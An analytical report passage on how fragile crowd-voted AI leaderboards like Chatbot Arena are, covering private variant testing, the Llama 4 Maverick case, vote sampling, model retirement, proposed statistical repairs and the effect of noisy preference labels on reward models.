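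When the versions' true scores differ, though, most of the gain is real. The table assumes 3,000 votes per version. Its last two columns also assume that the true scores have a standard deviation of 26 points.

| Versions tested | Gain if identical | Gain if they differ | Part of that due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 15 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 10 points | 41 points | 2 points |
| 20 | 12 points | 50 points | 3 points |
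| 50 | 14 points | 60 points | 3 points |

Luck contributes less when the versions differ, because the version with the top score is then usually one that voters really prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note behind Arena's reply, uses this to defend private testing. It argues that the researchers' simulation mixes real differences between models with random error, and that helping a company choose its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

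The researchers consider the same gain a distortion. In another of their simulations, a company with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival because it tests several versions while the rival submits only one.

Arena has the stronger argument if the company releases the version that won, since the ranking then describes a model people can use. But that version is better only at winning Arena votes, because a company that picks among 27 versions by Arena score selects for whatever Arena's voters reward, which may include length and formatting as well as accuracy.

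Arena also says that the part of the gain due to luck quickly disappears as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether votes from the private test still count. If they do, the best of 50 identical copies still has a lucky advantage of about 9 points after 2,000 new votes, 7 after 3,000 and 1 after 27,000. The leader in November was 7 points ahead with only about 4,300 votes in total, so luck of this size could decide first place.

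The researchers tried this on the real site in March 2025. Without telling Arena, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is ordinary noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, so two identical copies would finish at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a company could have used that noise to gain four places without improving its model, by keeping the higher score.

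They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least some of it is probably real.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1,417, but this was for "an experimental chat version" that differed from the downloadable model. The score put the experimental version in second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

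LMArena responded within days, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as intended and should have stated plainly that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and said it was adding the downloadable version and updating its rules. The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place, according to a user's post quoted in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

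Meta had at least labelled the version experimental. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it was trying out many variants, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly dont tell a researcher like me what to do*. The article also reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

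Luck is a poor explanation for a 30-place difference, since the best of 27 identical copies would gain only about 13 points after 3,000 votes. Voters did prefer the experimental version, and more votes would probably have confirmed its high score. The ranking was accurate, but for a model the public couldn't download. Arena argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, but that argument doesn't hold if the company then releases a different one.

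### Who gets the votes

The researchers measured how often Arena showed each provider's models by recording the highest share of a day's battles in which any single model from that provider appeared. This peak share was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and about 3% for the non-profit Allen AI.

These peaks are probably too high, for the same reason that the best of many private scores is. They come from daily samples of roughly 100 to 200 battles, and providers with more models had more chances of a lucky peak. But chance can't raise a 3% sampling rate to 34%, the share one private Google model reached when it appeared in 52 of 152 battles on a single day. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

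The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Anyone can download the weights of these models, but their licences restrict some uses. Another 41 models with fully open licences shared 8.9%. Arena objected that open models had received 40.9%, and that the researchers had reached 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure, so the disagreement is mostly about which models count as open.

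Unequal sampling doesn't by itself raise or lower a score, but it leaves the models that appear less often with wider intervals.

A company whose models appear more often also gets more prompts to learn from. Companies that run their own models see every prompt Arena sends them, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also offered providers up to 20% of the votes from a private test. Earlier prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

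To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They used an AI judge to compare each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
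| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers infer that Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-style prompts but not its general ability. Arena replies that a fixed test with an AI judge is weak evidence about its own ranking, which uses live prompts and human votes. The MMLU result is also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can become much better at conversation without learning more facts. The experiment suggests that companies with more Arena data have an advantage, but it doesn't show how many leaderboard points that advantage is worth.

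### When models leave

In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 models averaged ten battles or fewer, while Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The researchers say that Arena had "silently deprecated" all 205, but their breakdown by licence implies that the number was about 167. The percentages add up only if the 205 inactive models include about 38 that were officially listed as retired.

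About 80% of proprietary models were inactive, compared with 88% to 89% of open ones. Arena has good reasons to retire old or weak models, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean it treats open models unfairly.

A retired model's score reflects the prompts people sent while it was active, but the mix of prompts changes over time. In the researchers' data, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In the earlier example, model A beats B in 60% of English votes but only 35% of the others. A therefore leads by 28 rating points with the 2023 mix of languages but trails by 6 with the 2025 mix. If Arena had retired A in 2023, the votes between the two models would still show A ahead.

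The researchers simulated the same problem with four models and two types of task. Retiring one model halfway through, as the tasks changed, produced a completely different ranking. But the change they simulated was extreme. The retired model's chance of beating one rival rose from 10% on the first task to 80% on the second, a swing of about 620 points. The simulation shows that retirement can reorder the remaining models, but it doesn't show that this happens on Arena to anything like the same extent.

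Retirement can also weaken the links between models. If no votes connect two groups, the Bradley-Terry fit can't determine which group is better. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, limiting which models could be paired put four of them in the wrong places. The researchers warn that Arena's data could split in this way, but they don't show that it has.

To test removal on real votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted from each dataset the competitor whose removal they expected to change the ranking most, along with all its votes or games.

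| Data | Votes or games removed | Competitors that moved | Largest move | Changes to the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 4 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 30.3% | 0 | 0 places | 0 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places | 6 |

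The share of votes removed was a poor predictor of how much the ranking changed. Removing one of MT-bench's six models took away nearly a third of the votes but left the order of the other five unchanged, while removing one basketball team took away 0.5% of the games and changed the positions of 27 others. The best predictor was how well connected the removed competitor was to the rest. This fits the earlier point that votes on a third model can change the order of two others.

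The Arena ranking changed less than the count of 28 moved models suggests. The fall in Kendall's τ implies that only about 30 of the 1,953 remaining pairs changed order. Deleting a random 6% of the votes would probably have reversed some of those pairs too, since it typically shifts the gap between two models by about a quarter of a standard error. The test is also harsher than the retirement that *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated, in which a model stops receiving new votes but its old ones still count.

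### Arena's current rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. Arena's current policy adopts one of them fully:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Arena gives private results only to the provider, which may withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test multiple variants, subject to Arena's capacity |
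| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or several providers offer cheaper, better ones |
| Choose matchups to reduce uncertainty | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

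The policy also requires at least one public model in every battle and two public models in at least 20% of them. An April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave sampling new and leading models more often as an example of an adjustment, but the current text gives no examples. Arena says that reweighting battles keeps the scores unbiased however it samples. Reweighting can correct for how often models met, but it can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

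Arena's release rules are stricter than they were for Maverick. A model must be available to the public through its weights, a paid interface for developers or a consumer service. The one exception is an early release on Arena, for which the provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The provider then has two weeks to release that model more widely, and Arena removes the score if the two versions differ. Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could have stayed on the list only if Meta had also made that version public.

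In its reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release, but only if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. LMArena's policy from late 2025 kept the ten-variant threshold. The current policy marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary, however many variants the provider tested, until it has "enough" new votes, but doesn't give a number.

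Arena has also lowered its vote requirement. Under its late 2025 policy, a public model generally needed 3,000 votes before its ranking settled, or fewer if its confidence interval was narrow enough. The minimum is now 1,000, though Arena says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-scoring of 10 identical copies would gain about 17 points by chance, and the highest-scoring of 50 would gain about 25, which is nearly the gap between first and tenth place in November.

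## Tests of repairs: reporting, sampling and estimation

Login requirements and rate limits make strategic voting harder, and disclosing private tests would show readers which scores a company picked from many. None of these measures helps when honest votes leave two models almost tied, or when different voters would order the models differently. Researchers have proposed addressing those problems by changing how a leaderboard reports its scores, which models it pairs, what formula it uses and whose votes it pools.

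| Repair | Fragility it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible ranks | Chance variation | Tested against worst-case deletion |
| Robustness scores | Dependence on a few votes | Calculated for seven datasets |
| Targeted sampling | Chance variation | Tested with 12 added votes |
| Models of ties and correlations | Poor fit to the votes | Tested on 1.37 million Arena votes |
| Style correction | Voters' taste for length and formatting | Applied to Arena votes, without a randomized trial |
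| Outlier-resistant fits | Dependence on a few surprising votes | Proposed as future work |
| Majority-based rankings | Dependence on which models take part | Tested on ballots, simulations and a board game |
| Prompt-specific rankings | Changes in the mix of prompts | Tested on held-out votes and live on Arena |
| Confidence ratings, harder prompts, better judging | Weak signal | Recommended by an audit that did not test them |

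### Ranges of ranks and robustness scores

A leaderboard can publish every rank that a model's interval allows, as Arena now does with its rank spreads. Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,495–1,505 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,493 | 1,487–1,499 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,484 | 1,476–1,492 | 2–3 |

A's interval is entirely above C's, so A ranks first or second and C ranks second or third. B's interval overlaps both others, so B could rank anywhere. Listing the models simply as A, B, C would hide that the votes don't settle whether A or B is best.

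These sets account only for chance variation, and not for all of it. On a board with 427 models, about 21 of the 95% intervals will miss the true score even if the Bradley-Terry model is right, unless the operator widens them to allow for the number of models. A small change in a score can also change which models a set includes. If deleting some votes raised C's score by 4 points, its interval would reach 1,496 and overlap A's, and C would join the models that could be first.

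Huang and colleagues measured how easily this group changes by searching for the fewest deletions that would add a model to it or remove one.

| Data | Deletions that change the top score | Deletions that change the group that could be first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 25 |

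In four of these datasets, changing the group took between 4 and 15 times as many deletions as changing the leader. But the 29 deletions on Arena were only 0.05% of its votes. On Search Arena, the group was easier to change than the leader, because a new model could join the group by reaching the leader's interval without overtaking the leader.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also propose publishing robustness scores. The first is the number of changes that replaces the leader, divided by the largest number they allowed, 5% of the votes. The second is the uncertainty left after a fixed number of changes, as a share of the original uncertainty. The third is Kendall's τ after a fixed number of changes. An overall score averages the three, and a low score means a fragile ranking.

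The average obscures the most important result, which is how easily the leader changes. The main Arena file scores 0.656 and MT-bench 0.662, although their program needed 5 deletions to change the leader in the Arena file and 92 in MT-bench. The tennis data have the best first-place score of all seven datasets and the worst overall score. The uncertainty score also falls when added votes make the estimates more precise, so it penalizes datasets that are easy to improve. Some printed scores don't match the paper's own counts. MT-bench needed 46 flips out of an allowance of about 167, which gives 0.27, but the paper prints 0.048.

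Readers would learn more from a plain count of the deletions or flips that change the leader, as long as they know a better search might find a smaller number. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that an operator could respond to a low score by collecting more data or delaying an update, but did not test such a policy.

### Choosing which models meet

Direct votes between two close models are the most efficient way to determine their order. After 1,000 votes between two equal models, the standard error of the gap is 11 points. If voters instead compare each model 500 times with a third equal model, the standard error is 22 points, and reducing it to 11 would take 4,000 votes in total.

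Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared three ways of choosing matchups to narrow one target model's interval. Random sampling drew any pair. Their version of Arena's sampling rule considered only pairs that included the target, and picked the opponent with the largest value of

√(V/N) − √(V/(N + 1))

Here V is the estimated variance of the gap between the two models, and N is the number of votes on that pair so far. If V is the same, a pair with 10 votes scores about 30 times as high as a pair with 100.

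The influence-guided method estimated how much each possible vote would reduce the uncertainty in the target's score. It favoured opponents with scores close to the target's, because even matches provide the most information.

For each dataset, the researchers chose targets from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking and added 12 votes with each sampling method. On average, the target's interval narrowed by 0.37% with influence-guided sampling, 0.32% with the Arena-style rule and 0.02% with random sampling. Either of the first two reductions would shrink an interval of ±5 points to about ±4.98. In one dataset, the Arena-style rule did better than influence-guided sampling.

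Most of the advantage over random sampling came from choosing votes that involved the target. With 64 models, a random vote includes the target one time in 32, so 12 random votes will usually miss it. An average model in the main Arena file has about 1,800 votes, and 12 more against typical opponents should narrow its interval by about 0.3%. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer one targeted method to the other. It also used no new human votes. Instead, the program always recorded a win for the higher-rated model.

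Better sampling can't widen the gap between two models, so reversing the order of two close models still takes about the same small share of the votes. Extra votes make each strategic vote count for less, but showing a model more often also gives an attacker more chances to vote on it.

### Ties and correlated scores

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, gave ties their own probability instead of counting them as half-wins. One of their starting points was the Rao-Kupper model, in which voters call a tie when two models are too close to tell apart:

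P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + ν exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

With ν = 1.5, two equal models each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If model i's score is 1 higher than model j's, i wins 64% of the time, j wins 20% and they tie 16%.

The researchers fitted 30 versions of their formulas to 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 models. About a fifth of the votes were ties. Using one value of ν for every pair gave errors of more than 10% on ties, so they gave each model its own tie parameters, which let ν vary between pairs. This cut the errors by a factor of about 100. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the version they used for their main ranking has 20 tie parameters per model, or 2,580 in all, to describe 3,455 pairs.

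They also allowed the models' performances to be correlated. In these versions, the win rate depends on the score gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference in performance. A gap of 1 gives a 73% win rate if that standard deviation is 1, but 62% if it is 2. Two pairs with the same gap can therefore have different win rates, unlike in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The model with the higher score is still the favourite in every pair, so rock-paper-scissors patterns remain impossible.

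Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 12 versions of the formula. The top models' places changed little from version to version, while the lower models moved more. Including correlations changed the order more than the treatment of ties did. But every version used the same votes, so the comparison can't show how many votes could be deleted before each ranking changed.

### Length and style

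Voters may also reward long or heavily formatted answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as sports analysts add a term for home advantage. With length alone, the formula becomes

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + γz, where z = (length_i − length_j) / (length_i + length_j)

Dividing by the total length makes z a relative difference. It is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The software estimates γ and the scores together from all the votes.

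If γ is 0.6, an answer twice as long as its rival gains 0.2 on the raw scale, or 35 points, and wins 55% of the time against an equal model. That is the same advantage as in the earlier example, where 10% of voters always chose the longer answer. The correction assigns those 35 points to length and leaves the two models' scores equal.

When Li and colleagues corrected for length, headings, bold text and lists, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered far more than the other three features.

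The formula can't distinguish padding from an answer that is longer because it explains more. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomized trials. Until someone does, the corrected ranking is an estimate of which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, and it may penalize models for being thorough.

Later versions correct for more features. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added corrections for emojis and emotional tone, and gave the same warning about hidden causes. Scale AI's rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), also corrects for loading time. Each addition requires a judgement about what counts as style. Loading time isn't part of an answer's content, but a warm tone may be what a user wanted.

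### Surprising votes and majority rules

One possible repair is to give surprising results less weight, since the two votes that decided first place in the Arena audit were both upsets. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest such outlier-resistant fits only as future work. These fits would do little for two models whose votes come mostly from matches with each other or with equally strong rivals, because all those results are about equally surprising. They would also overrate favourites by discounting some losses that were deserved.

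Fang and colleagues describe simple counting methods, such as the Borda count, as another robust option. These methods ignore indirect comparisons, so a model that happened to face weak opponents would gain from its easy wins.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) changes the ranking's objective to finding the order that contradicts the fewest preferences. In the earlier example, 60 voters out of 100 ranked A, B, C and 40 ranked B, C, A, and the Bradley-Terry fit put B first. The order A, B, C contradicts 80 of the voters' pairwise preferences, compared with 100 for B, A, C and 120 for B, C, A, so the new method puts A first.

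Checking every order soon becomes impossible. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), which used the method to combine results from different games, notes that 16 competitors have about 21 trillion possible orders. Soft Condorcet Optimization instead gives each competitor a score and minimizes a smooth count of contradictions. Each pairwise preference adds

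1 / (1 + exp((s_winner − s_loser)/T))

where T controls the smoothing. The amount is near 0 if the winner has a much higher score and near 1 if it has a much lower one. Since a single preference can never add more than 1, an extreme upset has less pull on the scores than a close result does. In the Bradley-Terry model it has more.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that their method gives the top score to any competitor that beats every other one head to head. Adding copies of C to the example therefore couldn't displace A. On 865 sets of ballots from PrefLib, a public archive of preference data, the method's rankings on average ordered between 0% and 4.3% of pairs differently from the best possible ranking. In simulated tournaments, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the data were missing. It also beat the alternatives on held-out results from 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a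 board game for seven players.

These tests don't show that it would make Arena's ranking less fragile. A ballot or a Diplomacy game ranks several competitors at once, while an Arena vote compares only two. The main Arena file averages 29 votes per pair, so a head-to-head majority can easily depend on one or two votes. If the majorities form a cycle, no model beats all the others. Khalaf and colleagues tested a mix of models, which can handle a cycle by dividing the choice between several models but doesn't produce a single ranking.

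### Separate rankings for prompts and people

A ranking for one kind of prompt no longer depends on how common that kind is, but it uses far fewer votes. In 2024, LMSYS had 1.5 million votes overall and 280,000 on coding, which would make the coding confidence intervals about 2.3 times as wide as the overall ones.

Rankings on narrower topics are much less precise. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that SQL, a database language, appears in 0.6% of Arena prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that collecting those would take around a million votes in total. Today's board would need more. At the same rate, Arena's nine million votes would include about 55,000 on SQL, or 260 per model. The standard error would be about 22 points, while only 26 points separate first and tenth place overall.

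The researchers' alternative is a language model that reads a prompt and predicts a Bradley-Terry score for every model on that prompt. It can apply what it learned from votes on similar prompts. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested it on 41,507 others. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than guessing 50–50. The best version of the new model improved on the leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on guessing.

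Averaging the model's predictions over 100 to 250 prompts produced rankings close to the actual ones for Chinese and mathematics. Such rankings normally need thousands of votes. But the model had already learned from many votes in both categories, so the real saving is smaller, and these results don't guarantee that the method would work on a rare topic.

A live test is more convincing. In January 2025, Frick and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to the most promising of 34 models. They entered four versions of this combined system on Arena, each as a single competitor. All four scored higher than the best individual model, and the top version led it by 25 points. With 8,616 votes across the four, luck in picking the top version would add only about 8 points to that lead. So the differences between prompts are real and large enough to exploit. But the predictions depend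 only on the prompt, so they are the same for two people who ask the same question and want different answers.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The users' Bradley-Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43.

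Gârbacea and colleagues have too few votes per user to support their conclusion that the overall ranking fails most users. The users averaged 59 queries each, or about six votes per model, which gives a standard error of roughly 140 points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation would be about 0.6 even if every user had identical preferences. Both averages also come from the same votes, so differences in taste can't explain why one is ten times the other.

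A mixture model is a compromise between one ranking for everyone and one for each person. It assumes that the votes come from a few hidden groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, and estimates the size of each group. Fang and colleagues call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze".

### Better prompts, judges and votes

Huang and colleagues recommend removing uninformative prompts, sending specialist questions to people who can judge them, and having mediators check crowdsourced answers in detail. They tested none of these changes, and MT-bench's greater robustness is only weak evidence that they would help.

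Frick and colleagues' predictions give some support for choosing prompts more carefully. In them, OpenAI's o1 came out about level with the much smaller GPT-4o mini on some creative tasks, but well ahead on mathematics. Adding more mathematics prompts to a board would separate these two models more clearly, but the more robust ranking would answer a narrower question and be less informative about which model writes better stories.

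Huang and colleagues also suggest asking voters how confident they are and weighting their votes accordingly, which would recover some of the information that a plain vote discards. Suppose A and B split 100 votes evenly, but B's supporters are only half as confident as A's. Weighting by confidence gives A two-thirds of the total and a 120-point lead. But a strategic voter would always claim to be certain. If honest voters reported 50% confidence on average, each strategic vote would count twice as much as the average honest one.

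## Training experiments: what fragile preferences do to reward models

Developers also use votes between pairs of answers to train chatbots. They first use the votes to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as people would. They then use those scores to train the chatbot, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a few votes or voters can change a ranking, they might also change how a chatbot behaves.

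### The Bradley-Terry model with a neural network inside

For a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the usual training loss as

loss = −log σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Applying σ to the difference between two scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss depends on the chance the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the scores are equal, that chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher, the chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the chance is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Minimizing the total loss is the same maximum-likelihood fit that a leaderboard uses.

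Fitting a leaderboard directly adjusts a separate score for each AI model. Training a reward model instead adjusts one neural network, which scores any answer to any prompt. Fang and colleagues note that the reward model can therefore predict preferences between answers that nobody has judged.

Several of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and applies the same loss to the chatbot itself. An answer's reward is then

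r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the chatbot's probability of giving answer y, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference copy, and β sets the scale. Training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

### Why leaderboard results do not carry over

Deleting two votes changed first place in the Arena file, but that doesn't tell us how easily a reward model changes. The Arena file has an average of 29 votes per pair of models, whereas in RLHF each pair of answers usually gets a single judgement (Wu 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). If every answer had its own separate score, one judgement would be useless, because the best fit would put the winner infinitely far above the loser. A reward model can learn from such data only because it scores all answers with the same network parameters, so a vote on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers.

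This sharing can spread the effect of a few votes to many prompts. For example, if a reward model considers only length, and annotators chose the longer answer in 510 of 1,000 comparisons, the model slightly favours longer answers. Deleting 21 of those 510 choices makes it favour shorter answers on every prompt, including prompts that nobody judged.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a developer optimizes for it. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N answers and the one the reward model scores highest is used. With the length-only model, this would always be the longest answer before the deletion and the shortest afterwards, although the votes were nearly even both times. The change would be less extreme in practice because real reward models respond to many features and RLHF usually penalizes a chatbot for moving far from its starting point.

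The obvious outcome to test for a leaderboard is the order of the models. For a reward model, researchers must choose between testing a single prediction, accuracy on a set of test pairs, or the behaviour of a chatbot trained with it. Training the same network twice on the same votes can also give slightly different results, so a fair comparison needs several runs.

### Near-certain preferences

In the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in a near-certain preference can completely change the prediction for another pair:

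| A beats B | C beats B | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50.9% | 50% | 50.9% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The model calculates A's odds against C by dividing A's odds against B by C's odds against B. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, both have odds of 99 to 1, and the model gives them even chances against each other. If A's win rate rises to 99.9%, its odds become 999 to 1, about ten times C's. A's win rate rose by 0.9 percentage points in both the second and fourth rows, but the prediction moved by 0.9 points in one and 41 in the other.

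Very few votes separate a 99% win rate from a 99.9% one. If A and C each won 990 of 1,000 comparisons with B, deleting nine of A's ten losses, or 0.45% of the 2,000 comparisons, would raise the predicted chance that A beats C from 50% to 91%.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out when this happens. Their result for the Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to

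change in P(A beats C) per unit change in P(A beats B) = P(A beats C) × (1 − P(A beats C)) / [P(A beats B) × (1 − P(A beats B))]

In the third row of the table, this ratio is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the ratio has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty, and that this holds for a family of similar models.

The paper compares two reward models in an example where B beats C 2% of the time. The first model gives A a 99.99% chance of beating B, and the second gives A a 98.01% chance. Under the second model, A and C are evenly matched. Under the first, the paper reports A's chance of beating C as 96% in one place and 95% in another, but its formula gives 99.5%, so the two models differ by more than the paper reports.

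Sensitivity is high only when A and C are both almost certain to beat B, or both almost certain to lose to it. If every combination of the two win rates were equally likely, the ratio under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in only 0.3%. The practical risk therefore depends on how many near-certain preferences a dataset contains.

They also tested whether a trained chatbot behaves this way. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and they varied how often the second beat the third from 0% to 100% in five-point steps. No example compared the first with the third. Under the formula, the first animal's chance of beating the third should jump from 0% to 84% when the second's rate of beating the third rises from 0% to 5%.

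The chatbot's preferences did swing from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after fairly small changes in the data, but some of the swings happened where the formula did not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the chatbot's existing biases and difficulties in training caused this mismatch. The experiment is better evidence that abrupt changes occur than that the formula can predict where they occur.

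Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more answers at a time, because in their analysis the probability of a full ranking is less sensitive. But the arithmetic in the table stays the same, because the usual model for longer rankings makes the same predictions about pairs. Longer rankings would help mainly by comparing A with C directly. Another option is to weaken near-certain preferences during training, but the reward model would then understate real agreement.

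### Random label errors

Reward models tolerate many random errors in their training labels. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion, both tiny by current standards. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61%.

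The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's when 33% were. Wu treats this as damage that the usual accuracy test misses.

Some of the shrinkage is harmless, however, just as random votes on a leaderboard narrow the gaps but usually keep the order. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, swapping 22% of the labels halves the Bradley-Terry gap between them. That 22% lies between Wu's two results, but A stays ahead until half the labels are swapped.

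But the Wu study did find reversed preferences on 11% of pairs when 10% of labels were swapped, and on 44% when half were swapped. The models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped.

Wu then used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection, choosing from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. It disappeared at 50%, as it had to, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, every damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

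*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar test that replaced labels with random ones instead of swapping them. Random labels do less damage than swapped ones because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better answer higher, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with 25% random labels and to 75.7% with 50%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%, close to chance. Accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74% and 90% except when all labels were random. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

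### Errors on close comparisons

Real errors are probably spread unevenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that they concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts, where people disagree more.

Wu's results suggest that this matters. Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps in one test, and on the 30% with the largest gaps in another. Swapping the close pairs reversed 40% of the reward model's preferences, nearly as many as swapping half of all labels at random, while swapping the clear pairs reversed 23%.

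Wu's test is harsher than ordinary disagreement because it reversed every label on the close pairs, which gave the network a consistent false pattern to learn. Annotators who find two answers equally good will split roughly evenly, so many of their choices will cancel out. With their original labels, ambiguous pairs seem to contribute little. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models trained on HH-RLHF learned faster and generalized better from the dataset's more robust comparisons than from its ambiguous ones.

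Wu also tested how firmly people hold these preferences. Fifty paid participants chose between two AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

This is weaker evidence of bad labels than it appears, because the page showed only one answer and participants had to remember the other. They could have chosen carefully and still forgotten an answer. The same participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is more direct evidence that many of these choices are close.

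### Removing comparisons

No one seems to have published a worst-case deletion audit of a reward model. Huang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model is also used to train reward models, but they searched only leaderboard and sports data.

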